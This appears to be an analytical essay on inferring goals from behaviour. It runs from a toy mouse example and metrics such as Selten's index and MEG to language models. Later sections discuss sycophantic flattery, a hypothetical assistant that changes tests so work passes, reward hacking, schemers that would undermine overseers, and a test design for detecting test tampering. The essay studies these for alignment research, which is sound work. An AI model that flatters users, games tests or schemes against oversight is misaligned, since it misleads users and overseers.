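The first record favors "cheese" over "food" by 38 to 1. The second favors "food" over "any door" by a factor of 357, and "cheese" ranks below both, because a mouse that wanted only cheese would hardly ever choose the other food five times. Each morning with cheese doubles the odds of "cheese" over "food", since 0.9 is twice 0.45, and each morning with the other food divides them by 13.5. "Cheese" would therefore still be slightly ahead after eight mornings with cheese and two with the other food, but behind by 19 to 1 after seven and three.

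"Food" has to divide its 0.9 between two doors, so it gets less credit than "cheese" each time the mouse takes the cheese, without the observer adding a penalty for generality. "Both foods, in an unknown ratio" also loses credit. It gives the two food doors 0.9 in total, but the observer has to learn how the mouse divides its choices between them, and she starts by treating every ratio as equally likely. She has to average over all the ratios she considered possible beforehand, rather than pick one that fits the record perfectly after seeing it, so this flexible goal comes second on both records.

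"Staying alive" isn't in the table because it would have the same numbers as "food" as long as none of the rooms is dangerous. We might be able to tell the two goals apart by putting a cat beside the food one morning, but not by observing even ten thousand more mornings without danger.

The last row is a goal the observer invents afterwards, to go through exactly the doors the mouse went through, in the same order. It fits the record perfectly, but there are 4¹⁰ (1,048,576) possible sequences, and a prior spread evenly over them cancels that advantage and leaves the goal tied with "any door".

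"Cheese" has a milder version of this problem. If the observer would have named the other food just as readily had the mouse preferred it, she should divide the prior for "one favourite food" between the two. This reduces the odds of "cheese" over "food" from 38 to 1 to about 19 to 1.

### Hit rate minus area

The figures of 0.9 and 1/30 were assumptions, and an observer may have no good way to choose such numbers. An index associated with the economist Reinhard Selten needs only a list of the options that each goal allows. Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, traces it to a 1983 paper by Selten and Krischker and to Selten's analysis of 1991. The index is

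hit rate − area

where the hit rate is the share of observations that the goal allows, and the area is the share of all possible options that it allows. On the first record, "cheese" scores 0.9 − 0.25 = 0.65, "food" scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and "any door" scores 1 − 1 = 0. On the second, the scores are 0.25, 0.5 and 0. The index therefore selects the same goal as the likelihoods did each time. A goal that names doors at random has an expected score of 0, and so do the claims that the mouse might do anything and that it will do nothing on the list.

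Dividing the hit rate by the area would also penalise broad goals, but it would favour very narrow ones. Suppose a mouse takes the cheese 60% of the time, the other food 30% of the time and each of two empty rooms 5% of the time. The ratio is 2.4 for "cheese" and 1.8 for "food", but the hit rate minus the area is 0.35 for "cheese" and 0.4 for "food", so Selten's index favours "food". Cueva explains that an observer who wants the highest ratio should predict only the single most likely outcome, while one who wants the highest difference should include every outcome that is more likely than average. Selten considered the second rule a sensible compromise. He also showed that the difference follows from a few requirements, including that a comparison of two theories depend only on the difference between their hit rates and the difference between their areas. Someone who rejects that requirement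 can reasonably set a different threshold for choosing "food" over "cheese".

The index gives no protection against goals invented after the data are in. Suppose the observer waits until the ten mornings are over and then lists the door the mouse took on each one. As a goal, this list allows one door in four each morning and is never wrong, so it scores 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, more than any other goal on either record. If she counts whole sequences of ten doors as the options, the area shrinks to about one in a million and the score rises to almost 1. The area measures how much the chosen goal allows, but not how many equally narrow goals she could have chosen instead. So the index is fair only for goals that she fixed in advance or tests on new mornings.

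Cueva proposes a related score, which treats a theory as a code for recording data and measures how much the code shortens the record. For the four doors, "cheese" scores 0.50 and "food" 0.34 on the first record, while "cheese" scores 0.10 and "food" 0.34 on the second. The score is stricter than Selten's index. If the mouse had taken the cheese on only three mornings out of ten, "cheese" would have had an index of 0.05 but a compression score of −0.10, meaning that using it as a code would have made the record longer. Cueva found such a case in data from a Prisoner's Dilemma experiment, where the best theory that only listed allowed outcomes had a positive index and a negative compression score.

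The same paper shows that the breadth of a theory can be hard to see from its form. Cueva simulated choices between gambles using two theories. Each had two adjustable numbers, but one could fit a much wider range of behaviour. When the narrower theory had produced the data, two standard criteria that penalise only the number of adjustable numbers selected it 48% of the time. A criterion based on how many possible datasets each theory could fit selected it 99% of the time. An observer who compares goals should likewise count the behaviours each goal allows, however short or long its description is.

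### The index in economics and on language models

Economists use Selten's index to judge whether a test of rational choice was hard to pass. A shopper who buys one basket when she could have afforded another reveals that she likes her choice at least as much. The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, forbids cycles in these comparisons. If her purchases satisfy it, some well-behaved utility function fits them. The area in Selten's index is the share of all possible purchases that would satisfy the axiom.

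This share can be very large. In an illustration with two budgets, Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, calculate an area of about 0.82 with two goods and 0.95 with three. In simulations with prices about as varied as those in real grocery data, ten shopping trips and 24 goods give an area of 0.9996. A shopper who passes that test gets an index of only 0.0004, since spending the same budgets at random would almost always pass too. This happens because a cycle requires at least one basket to be heavily weighted towards goods with particular prices, and when there are many goods, most ways of dividing a budget spread it thinly over all of them.

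Making the hypothesis more specific helps more than collecting more data. Even with 50 trips, the area reaches 0.95 at 20 goods. But if the 24 goods fall into six groups of four, and the shopper's preferences within each group don't depend on what she buys from the others, the area drops to at most 0.07. If her total utility is also the sum of a separate utility from each group, the area drops to 0.005.

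When calculating the area is too hard, researchers can estimate it by testing their theory on simulated random choosers. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026) compares theories of imperfect choice in this way. In one dataset, 82 people made choices that didn't fit the standard theory, and at least one of three theories of imperfect choice perfectly explained the choices of 77 of them. That is impressive only if the theories would have explained a far smaller share of the simulated choosers.

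Researchers have also applied a version of the index to AI. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023) reports tests in which GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, divided budgets between pairs of goods. The researchers scored each set of choices for consistency with GARP, where 1 is perfect, and subtracted the average score of random choices from the same budgets. The results ranged from 0.274 to 0.281 for GPT across four kinds of decision, and from 0.244 to 0.266 for human subjects. According to *Revealed Rationality* (2026), GPT's scores before the subtraction averaged above 0.997, so random choices must have scored about 0.72. Choosing at random would therefore have earned most of GPT's near-perfect score, but GPT still beat random choice by slightly more than the human subjects did.

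*Revealed Rationality* notes that these tests used only two goods and few budgets, and suggests that methods based on GARP may rule out more patterns of choice in richer settings, because data from language models is easy to collect. Crawford and Tian's results suggest caution, since adding goods makes the axiom easier to satisfy unless the tests also add suitable budgets or restrictions.

Comparing a model's choices with random ones can also reveal habits. In *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024), this comparison helped researchers identify several models that had chosen "Option 1" every time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the results of such tests vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject.

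### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose a measure that starts from a particular goal and allows for mistakes. They define a system as goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that assuming it is optimising that function predicts its decisions well. They present this as a formal version of Dennett's view.

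To apply it, an observer has to say what a system with that goal would do, and a clumsy system may have the same goal as a skilful one. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of success that the system could achieve. For each level, they take the policy that achieves it while being as random as possible in every other respect. Randomness here means entropy, which gives the measure its name, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. In ordinary decision problems these policies follow the softmax rule, with a different β for each level of success. The observer picks the β that best predicts the system, and calculates

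MEG = average over the system's behaviour of the sum, over its decisions, of [log πβ(d) − log(1/n)]

where πβ(d) is the probability that the softmax policy gives to the decision d that the system made, n is the number of options and the logarithms are natural. The second term is what a random guess would score, so MEG measures how much better the goal predicts than chance does.

In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right and moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting softmax policy also moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, and its average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. A random guess scores ln 0.5 = −0.69, so MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always found the cheese would get 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. Doubling every utility doesn't change MEG, because the observer can adjust β to compensate.

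β can also be negative. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets 0.69 as well, which fits the idea that its behaviour is no accident but not the claim that it wants cheese. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such cases a minus sign.

MEG agrees with the earlier methods on the mouse at four doors. On the first record, it is 0.95 per morning for "cheese", 0.69 for "food" and 0 for "any door". On the second, it is 0.14, 0.69 and 0.

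MacDermott and colleagues also prove that MEG is 0 for any utility function that the system can't affect. If nothing the mouse does changes the utility, all its policies do equally well. The most random of them chooses each action with equal probability, so it predicts the mouse's actions no better than chance. The constant reward, which made every policy optimal, gets 0 for the same reason.

Their experiments used a small grid called CliffWorld, in which an agent tries to reach a goal in the top right corner, with a cliff along the top row and a wind blowing towards the cliff. In the first experiment they mixed an optimal policy with random moves. As the proportion of random moves rose from 10% to 90%, MEG for the environment's own reward fell from 2.4 to almost 0. They also used a neural network to search for the utility function that best predicted the behaviour, and MEG measured this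 way fell from 26.1 to 0.09.

The gap between 2.4 and 26.1 is surprisingly large, since the agent still mostly pursued the reward when 10% of its moves were random. One possible reason is that, under the softmax rule, mistakes are rarer the more reward they lose. A random move is as likely to be a step towards the cliff as a harmless detour, so the reward the agent is pursuing may predict its behaviour poorly. MEG makes weaker assumptions about competence than perfect rationality does, but it still depends on an assumption about the kind of mistakes the system makes.

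The second experiment widened the goal from one square to two, three and four, and measured MEG for an optimal policy each time. MEG for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 21.4 and 16.8, then rose slightly to 18.9. The overall drop came from the task getting easier, since success at an easier task is weaker evidence of a goal. MEG for the best utility function stayed between 32 and 36. The optimal policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only the squares it headed for predicted it better than the true reward did.

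### Why narrower targets get higher scores

In that experiment, an observer who picked the highest-scoring goal would have attributed a narrower goal than the one the researchers computed the policy for. This can happen whenever she lets the utility function vary. "Both foods, in whatever ratio fits best" has a MEG of 1.06 per morning on the first record, compared with 0.95 for "cheese". It came second to "cheese" when the observer had to average over the ratios, but with MEG she can choose the best ratio afterwards without a penalty.

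A theorem in the paper has a similar consequence for more distant goals. Suppose the mouse's choices affect its survival only through what it eats. For any utility function about survival, we can give each meal a utility equal to the average survival utility that follows from it. The new function predicts the same behaviour, so the best score for goals about meals is at least as high as the best score for goals about survival. MacDermott and colleagues draw the encouraging conclusion that an observer needn't look far into the future, because a system with goals for next week will also appear to have goals for tomorrow. But the theorem also means that in such cases "staying alive" can never score higher on MEG than the best goal about food, even if the mouse eats only to live.

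At the extreme, the observer could let utility depend on the system's own actions. Every policy that never randomises would then get the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly what that policy does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by having the observer specify what utility may depend on, and exclude the actions. They accept that the score depends heavily on this choice, and say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would not reveal much. So the observer can use MEG to rank "cheese" against "food", but she has to come up with both descriptions herself.

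### The missing cheese, the stone and the black hole

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) take this kind of objection much further and argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They begin with three variations on the mouse example.

In the first, the grid contains no cheese. Every policy is then equally good at obtaining cheese, so a mouse that wanders at random does as well as any other. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the definition is too permissive, because it would count any agent as goal-directed towards anything it can't influence. But the theorem about utilities the system can't affect gives this mouse a MEG of 0. Rajcic and Søgaard reply in a footnote that 0 is also the highest score any behaviour could get in that grid, so it doesn't show that the mouse lacks the goal. That is true, and it fits with how MacDermott and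 colleagues describe MEG, as a measure of the evidence for a goal. They add that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness. The mouse may still want cheese, but an observer would have to watch it elsewhere to find out.

The second case replaces the mouse with a stone. The stone can't move, so it does as well as any stone could. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the theorem may already cover this case. The formula gives the same answer, because a stone has only one option and the logarithm of 1 is 0.

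In the third case, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard think the theorem may not apply here, because the mouse's choices lead to different states along the way, even though the utility is the same. But if utility depends only on ending up in the black hole, the proof still covers this case. All policies then have the same expected utility, which is all the last step of the proof uses, so MEG is 0. If the supposed goal is to reach the black hole quickly, or from the left, the mouse can affect the utility and MEG may be positive. MEG therefore depends on which goal the observer has in mind, but it has a definite value once the observer specifies that goal precisely.

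Their objection about granularity is harder to answer. They ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese or any piece, whether it would settle for cream cheese, and whether legal ownership of the cheese would satisfy it. In general, they want a way to distinguish a goal with a list of conditions from one with the same list plus one more. If the extra condition held on every occasion the observer has seen, no score based on those occasions can distinguish the two goals. An observer could test any particular condition in new situations, but other conditions will always remain untested.

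"Measuring Goal-Directedness" also considers two mice that each choose a direction while taking account of what the other will do. The diagrams behind MEG don't allow two decisions to depend on each other, and the game-theoretic methods that do allow it quickly require too much computation. This is a serious practical limit for AI systems that work with people or with one another, though such a system may still have a goal when measuring it is impractical.

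Rajcic and Søgaard think that looking inside the system doesn't remove the difficulty. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard take this as evidence that networks don't encode goals directly. The evidence is weak, because networks with very different weights can do the same task, and a classifier that fails on raw weights might succeed on the network's activity as it runs.

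They conclude that a score for goal-directedness describes how well a system fits a particular model of it, rather than a property of the system alone. They would prefer to study how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations with many agents, but are open to using the existing measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions. Their argument that goal-directedness is not objective doesn't imply that every answer is equally good. Two observers who agree on the candidate goals, the options and the rule for mistakes will both conclude that "cheese" predicts the first mouse better than "food". But the observers have no neutral way to agree on the candidate goals, which is a large problem for language models.

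### Allowing for what a system can do and what it believes

Some later work tries to separate a system's goals from its abilities. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a 2025 method by Everitt and others that uses controlled tests to estimate what a system can do, then measures how fully it uses those abilities on a larger task. They think the method could handle the stone and the black hole, since even the best behaviour available to either would be very limited. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that the method showed goal-directedness in language models to be measurably different from performance.

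Arghal and colleagues studied what a system believes as well as what it does. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, navigate text mazes to a goal square. Reflecting or rotating the maze, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly change its performance. This counts against overly narrow descriptions of its goal, such as "go towards the top right". They also trained probes on the model's internal activity and recovered a rough map of where the model believed it and the goal were. Its moves were broadly consistent with this map. An observer who has the map can judge a wrong turn by what the model apparently believed, and is less likely to mistake an error about the maze for a different goal.

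One of their tests bears directly on how to describe the goal. When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. In another maze with two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs.

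"Reach the goal square" still predicts this model very well, since 97.2% of its moves in the maze without a door were optimal. Adding "and collect keys" would predict some of the remaining moves, but it may misdescribe the model's goal. The model may have learned from other games that keys are usually useful, in which case its goal is only to reach the square and the detours come from a mistaken belief.

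## Attributing general desires such as pleasing the user

A user shows a chatbot a weak poem she has written, and the chatbot calls it moving. In a new conversation, she says that a stranger wrote it, and the chatbot calls it sentimental. Small changes to a prompt often change a language model's opinions and stated preferences like this. Neither a desire to encourage poets nor a desire to uphold literary standards would explain both replies. A desire to please the user seems to explain both, but it would have explained the opposite replies just as easily.

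### One desire, many agents or a patchwork

Goldstein and Levinstein's first reply to the problem of instability was to treat each conversation as a separate agent. If someone asks a model for poetry one day and plays chess against it the next, then on this view the agent in the second conversation wants to win at chess and has no interest in poetry. Chess, poetry and programming are all difficult, and the model does them well, so a desire to succeed at the task explains a good deal about each conversation. Whether the conversation or the model has the goal is a separate problem. An observer can usually identify the desire from the prompt, but Goldstein and Levinstein worry that a desire which merely repeats the user's instructions may not be the agent's own.

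Goldstein and Levinstein's second reply supposes that one stable desire to please lies behind all the conversations. If this is right, the chatbot never changed its mind about the poem. It said what it thought would please, and at least one of its replies didn't match what it believed. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that unstable answers would then be evidence of lying rather than evidence that the model has no beliefs. But an observer who agrees with them can no longer rely on the chatbot's statements to learn its beliefs, which she needs to know to predict how it will try to please.

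Millière (2025), in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, argues that training a model to be helpful, honest and harmless only strengthens separate dispositions, with no desire unifying them. On his account, when two dispositions conflict, the wording of the prompt activates one more strongly, and that one determines the reply. The model doesn't weigh one norm against the other, as a person can. Goldstein and Levinstein call the possible result a "patchwork" and think it weakens the case for attributing desires. But they also find the long, well-organised work of coding agents hard to dismiss, and they leave the question open.

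Millière found that DeepSeek's R1, which reasons before it answers and so may seem to deliberate, sometimes noted a concern in its reasoning and then ignored it in its answer. He also reports early signs that training a model to reason about its developer's rules makes it apply them more accurately. His examples come from models released by early 2025, so they are weak evidence about what newer models do.

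A model that wants to please the user should give much the same reply when she rewords her request without changing what she seems to want. A model with a patchwork of dispositions may not, because the new words may activate a different disposition. To tell the two apart this way, an observer has to know whether the rewording changed what the model thinks the user wants.

### Why a desire to please predicts nothing by itself

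A mouse that wants cheese will go where it believes the cheese is, so an observer can predict where it will go from that one belief. A chatbot that wants to please the user will do whatever it believes she wants, which could be to offer praise, criticism or a recipe, or to say nothing. To predict its reply, the observer needs to know what the chatbot believes the user wants. Judging whether that reply would really please her also requires knowing what she actually wants.

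Suppose ten users each show the chatbot a poem, and it praises six of the poems and criticises four. The observer concludes that it wants to please, because six of the users must have seemed to want encouragement and four must have seemed to want criticism. She could have explained any other sequence of praise and criticism in the same way, just as a desire for cheese can explain the mouse's choice of any door if the observer decides afterwards what the mouse believed. The ten replies are therefore no evidence that the chatbot wants to please.

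Suppose she settles the other two claims first. She recruits five users who want encouragement and five who want criticism, and has each of them say so. In a separate copy of each conversation, she asks the chatbot what the user is hoping for, and it answers correctly every time. The desire to please now predicts a particular reply to each user. Suppose that a chatbot with this desire gives the predicted reply with probability 0.9. If nine of the ten replies match, the probability of the record is 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 0.039, for a chatbot with the desire and about 0.001 for one that tosses a coin. The record is then about 40 times more probable if the chatbot has the desire. If only five match, it is about 165 times more probable if the chatbot tosses a coin.

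A chatbot that praised every poem would match the requests of exactly five users. Half of these users asked for something else and the chatbot apparently knew it, so its constant flattery counts heavily against a desire to please, even though flattery may look like the clearest sign of one.

Finding out only what the users want would not have been enough, because the observer could excuse every mismatch between those wants and the chatbot's behavior by saying the chatbot had misread the user.

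### Can anyone measure a model's beliefs separately?

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a single number, interpreted as a degree of belief, can predict many different responses from the same model. They used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model read a patient's details and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read a transcript of Werewolf, a game in which most players try to identify hidden enemies, and judged whether a certain player was a werewolf. In the third, it read about a social science experiment and judged which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

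The researchers asked for 16 responses to each case. In three, the model reported how likely it thought the event was, as a number, as a range and in words. The other 13 were decisions, such as whether to screen the patient. Twelve of these came with a rule, which was either a minimum probability for saying yes, a ratio of how bad the two kinds of error are, or the odds of a bet. The rules were matched across the three forms. For example, a minimum probability of 20% corresponds to a missed case being four times as bad as a false alarm, and to a bet that wins four points or loses one. A model's probability estimate therefore determines what all 12 answers should be. If it puts the risk of kidney disease at 15%, it should say yes when the minimum is 5% or 10% and no when it is 20% or 33.3%, in all three forms.

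To infer the belief, Smolin and Wilder assumed that each decision follows a simple curve:

log odds of saying yes = α + β × log odds of the believed probability

where β is positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. They fitted α and β separately for each type of decision. The restriction matters because, as they point out, a single number could encode any behaviour at all if the curves were flexible enough. They then took new cases, inferred the belief from the three reports alone and predicted the 13 decisions, and did the same in reverse.

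They tested nine models: DeepSeek V3.2, three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, GLM-5, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked about 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly (guessing would give 50%) and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the responses. Predictions were much less accurate for the weaker models, which also tended to apply different thresholds to equivalent rules, often requiring a higher probability to accept a bet. For the best models, asking directly for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of the belief inferred from all the other responses.

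This is good evidence that an observer can measure some beliefs of capable models without relying on the behaviour she wants to explain. But the beliefs concerned facts with two possible values, not what a user wants, and a model has less reason to distort its answer about a stranger's kidneys than its answer about what the user hopes to hear. The researchers also told the model which rule to follow in most of the decisions, so they knew the goal and had to infer only the belief, whereas an observer of the chatbot has to infer both.

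Another of their experiments shows a risk in asking about beliefs in a separate conversation. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each case five times from the same starting point, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's answers to a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. So a model's belief in one conversation is evidence about its belief in another, but the observer will get a better estimate by placing her question after the reasoning that led to the reply.

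### What models assume about users

Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, come closer to finding the belief she needs. They asked models to state their assumptions about the user, and "seeking validation" was the most frequent two-word phrase in the answers. They also trained probes to detect these assumptions in the models' internal activity, and used the probes to make replies more or less sycophantic (prone to flatter or agree with users too much). This suggests the assumptions help cause the replies and are not just explanations the model generates when asked.

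Cheng and colleagues hypothesise that sycophancy arises from false assumptions, such as an underestimate of how often users want information rather than reassurance. If they are right, an observer who sees a chatbot flatter its users may be wrong to conclude that it cares more about their approval than about their good. The chatbot may be trying to give users what they want but be mistaken about what that is. Correcting the mistake would change that chatbot's behaviour, but it would not by itself stop a chatbot that flatters a user despite knowing she wants criticism.

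*Social Priors* (2026) repeated the test on 300 requests for advice, using an original model and four altered versions of it. The original model's assumptions predicted how much its replies validated the user, with a correlation of 0.31, a modest link that accounts for about a tenth of the variation. In three of the altered versions, the correlation was between 0.15 and 0.35. In the fourth, labeled antisocial, it was −0.02. There, a different belief, that the user was right, predicted validation instead, which an observer who measured only one assumption would have missed.

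Even a strong correlation would not rule out a patchwork of narrower dispositions. A model might be disposed to soothe anyone who seems upset without having a general desire to please. To support attributing the general desire, an observer would have to show that the same model becomes blunt when it thinks the user wants bluntness, becomes brief when it thinks she wants brevity, and also adapts to other wants that its training probably didn't link to a particular response.

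### Pleasing people and appearing to please them

An experimenter can also fix a belief by writing it into the scenario. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, gave models stories in which someone asks for an opinion of, say, a cake she has baked. The story states what the speaker really thinks, from one star to five, and the model picks one of eight replies, such as "terrible" or "not amazing". The researchers then fitted a formula that psychologists had developed for polite speech in humans:

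total utility = (weight × informing) + (weight × pleasing) + (weight × appearing)

"Informing" is the logarithm of the probability that the listener will infer the true rating, and "pleasing" is the average rating she will infer. "Appearing" increases with how clearly she will infer that the speaker has some chosen balance of honesty and kindness. Speakers choose what to say by the softmax rule.

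A speaker's choice of words can reveal the weights, as in this example of a one-star cake, which leaves out "appearing". Suppose "terrible" makes the listener certain the cake got one star, "not amazing" makes her think one, two, three and four stars are equally likely, and "amazing" makes her 99% sure of five and 1% sure of one. The scores for informing are then 0, −1.39 and −4.61, and the scores for pleasing are 1, 2.5 and 4.96. If the two weights add up to 1, the speaker's best choice is "terrible" when her weight on informing is above 0.52, "not amazing" when it is between 0.43 and 0.52, and "amazing" when it is below 0.43. If the story hadn't fixed the speaker's opinion, "amazing" might only have meant that she liked the cake.

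Murthy and colleagues tested the fitted weights on held-out responses and found an average squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for random weights. When they told models to make people feel good instead of giving informative feedback, the weight on informing fell and the weight on appearing rose, while the weight on pleasing stayed low. According to the formula, the models were trying to look kind more than to leave the listener with a high opinion of her cake. The researchers suggest that this may be a signature of sycophancy, and that testing models deliberately trained to be sycophantic would help confirm it.

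However, the formula assumes that every listener is happier the more stars she infers. This is false of a baker who wants harsh criticism before a competition, and a speaker who gave it to please her would appear to care only about informing her. The study establishes the speaker's opinion independently but assumes what the listener wants.

### Four general desires

"Pleasing the user" can also mean several things. An assistant might want to follow the user's instructions, win her approval, score well with the *grader* (the person or program that scores its replies in training), or serve her interests. All four desires are generic, but only some are higher-order. Wanting approval is higher-order because approval is an attitude of the user's. Wanting a high score may not be, because the grader may be a program with no desires. Wanting to serve the user's interests may not be either, because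 people can want things that are bad for them.

The table shows what an assistant with each desire would do in six situations, provided that it understands the situation correctly.

| Situation | Follow instructions | Win approval | Score well | Serve interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She asks for the boiling point of water. The grader checks the number. | Give it | Give it | Give it | Give it |
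| She asks for the errors in an essay she is proud of. The grader has a list of them. | Name them | Play them down | Name them | Name them |
| She wants a program repaired without changes to its tests, and will read the code. The repair is too hard. The grader counts passing tests. | Admit failure | Admit failure | Change the tests | Admit failure |
| She says to email "everyone", clearly meaning her team. The grader knows this. | Email the whole company | Email the team | Email the team | Email the team |
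| She wants a flight number and nothing else, but her passport is about to expire. The grader checks the format. | Number only | Number and warning | Number only | Number and warning |
| It is 2 a.m. before her exam, and she asks for another round of a quiz. The grader rewards long conversations. | Play on | Play on | Play on | Suggest sleep |

Most everyday requests are like the question about the boiling point of water. An assistant could answer a million of them perfectly without giving an observer any reason to prefer one column to another. The other rows are informative only because they specify what the user will see and what the grader checks. If the assistant thought the user would never read the code, a desire for her approval would also give it a reason to change the tests. "Follow instructions" needs clarifying too, since an assistant that follows the intended meaning of an instruction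 would email only the team.

Users sometimes approve of replies that do not serve their interests. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that sycophantic replies increased people's trust in the models that gave them, and warns that such replies can distort people's decisions and weaken their sense of accountability. It adds that users' favourable feedback can worsen the problem, because developers train models to suit users' immediate preferences. When a reward model fitted to those preferences grades the replies, the reply that wins the user's approval will usually also score well, but a different reply will sometimes serve the user's interests better.

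### Motives that training can't tell apart

The AI safety researchers Mallen and Shlegeris developed the *behavioral selection model* to predict which motives training will produce. Mallen's later post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes it in terms of *cognitive patterns*, meaning whatever inside a system drives its behaviour. Training strengthens the patterns that lead to rewarded actions. The model predicts that the patterns most likely to control the system after its release are those whose actions in training did most to get them selected.

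Several kinds of motive do well by this standard. A *fitness-seeker* wants to be selected, or wants something closely tied to that, such as reward. A *schemer* has some other long-term goal, which could be almost anything, and seeks selection to gain the power to pursue it. A *kludge* is a bundle of narrower aims that happened to earn reward in training, such as flattering users and writing programs that recognise the test cases.

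Suppose the raters in training liked praise for poems. A fitness-seeker praises a weak poem to get the reward, a schemer praises it to avoid being changed before release, and a kludge praises it because training gave it the aim of saying nice things about poems. An observer sees the same reply from all three. After release, the fitness-seeker has a reason to keep flattering people only if it expects to be graded or to have its conversations used in further training. The schemer might start to undermine its overseers if it saw a good opportunity, and the kludge would keep praising poems.

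This makes trained behaviour poor evidence about motives. If every surviving motive leads to the rewarded behaviour, seeing that behaviour doesn't change their relative odds. It does count against motives that would have received less reward. As a toy illustration, suppose that three motives begin with equal influence and that each round of training multiplies a motive's influence by its average score. The desire for approval and the desire for a high score from the grader each average 1. The desire to serve the user's interests averages 0.99, because raters occasionally prefer flattery to useful advice. After 500 rounds, the desire to serve the user's interests has less than 1% of the influence of either of the others (0.99⁵⁰⁰ is about 0.007), which are still exactly equal. Real training adjusts a network's weights and doesn't follow this rule, but the example shows how selection can remove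 one motive and give no information about which of the others remains.

Mallen applies the point to *reward hacking*, in which a system gets a high score without doing the task properly. People often conclude from reward hacking that the system wants reward. If it does, a more capable system with the same desire might find unanticipated ways to get it, such as manipulating people. A kludge that learned a few tricks in training is much less likely to pursue unfamiliar strategies competently. So two systems with the same record of cheating could require very different precautions.

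### Objections to the selection model

Mallen notes an assumption behind the claim that the successful motives all produce the same behaviour in training, which is that only one way of behaving earns the most reward. If praising a poem and gently criticising it earn equal reward, different motives can produce different behaviour even in training. Real systems also fall short of the best possible behaviour, and their mistakes may differ with their motives. By looking closely at those mistakes, an observer could learn something about the motives that would be hidden in the idealised model.

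Another objection is that a system's motives depend on where it started as well as on selection. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that language models learn from vast amounts of human writing before any training in how to behave. They have to understand early on what people mean by helpfulness and honesty, and the essay argues that this makes such concepts more likely to shape their motives. It concedes that a system can understand a concept without caring about it. Applied to the toy example, the objection is that the three motives didn't begin with equal influence. This is compatible with the selection model, but the observer then needs evidence about the starting point to choose between motives that training rewards equally.

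Murthy and colleagues found some support for this. They trained two small models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on two sets of feedback, using two methods for each, and tracked the weights in the politeness formula throughout. Most of the change came in the first quarter of training. Qwen ended with more weight on informing, and Llama with more on appearing, whichever feedback they received. The starting model seemed to matter more than the feedback or the method. But each model went through the feedback only once, and longer training might have brought their weights closer together.

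Another difficulty, on Millière's account, is that there may be no motive to find. The selection model allows for this, because a cognitive pattern need not be a desire, and a kludge is already close to a patchwork. But a kludge that aims to flatter should find new ways to flatter when the old ones stop working, whereas a mere disposition to produce flattering phrases would keep producing those phrases.

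Mallen himself thinks the most important omission is reflection. A system that reasons about what it wants may change its motives in ways that no reward selected for, and he says this might even be the main cause of AI motives. He also expects something like cultural evolution once systems can remember more, learn continually and communicate with other copies of themselves. He compares this to humans, who get much of their motivation from culture rather than from natural selection. If he is right, motives may keep changing after release, and an observer who correctly inferred what an assistant wanted at the end of training could be wrong about it a year later.

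## Testing an attributed goal

A coding agent that deletes a failing test may want a passing score, or it may want a working program and think the test is obsolete. To find out which, an experimenter has to put the agent in a situation where the two goals would lead to different actions.

She first writes down the rival goals and the beliefs each one needs. The agent might think the test is obsolete, so she has a colleague write a new test and leave a dated note explaining it. She then adds a bug that makes the test fail and that the agent can't repair in the time available. If the agent could repair the bug, it would do so whichever goal it had, because a repaired program also gets a passing score. With this bug, an agent that wants the score should tamper with the test, and one that wants a working program should report that it couldn't fix the bug.

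Next she writes down her predictions as numbers, before running the test. Suppose she expects an agent that wants the score to tamper in 80% of runs, and an agent that wants a working program to tamper in 5%. One run with tampering then favours the score goal by 16 to 1, and one honest report favours the working-program goal by nearly 5 to 1. Recording this in advance prevents her from deciding afterwards that an agent that tampered was only tidying up. She should also note what would count against both goals, such as the agent abandoning the bug to rewrite the documentation.

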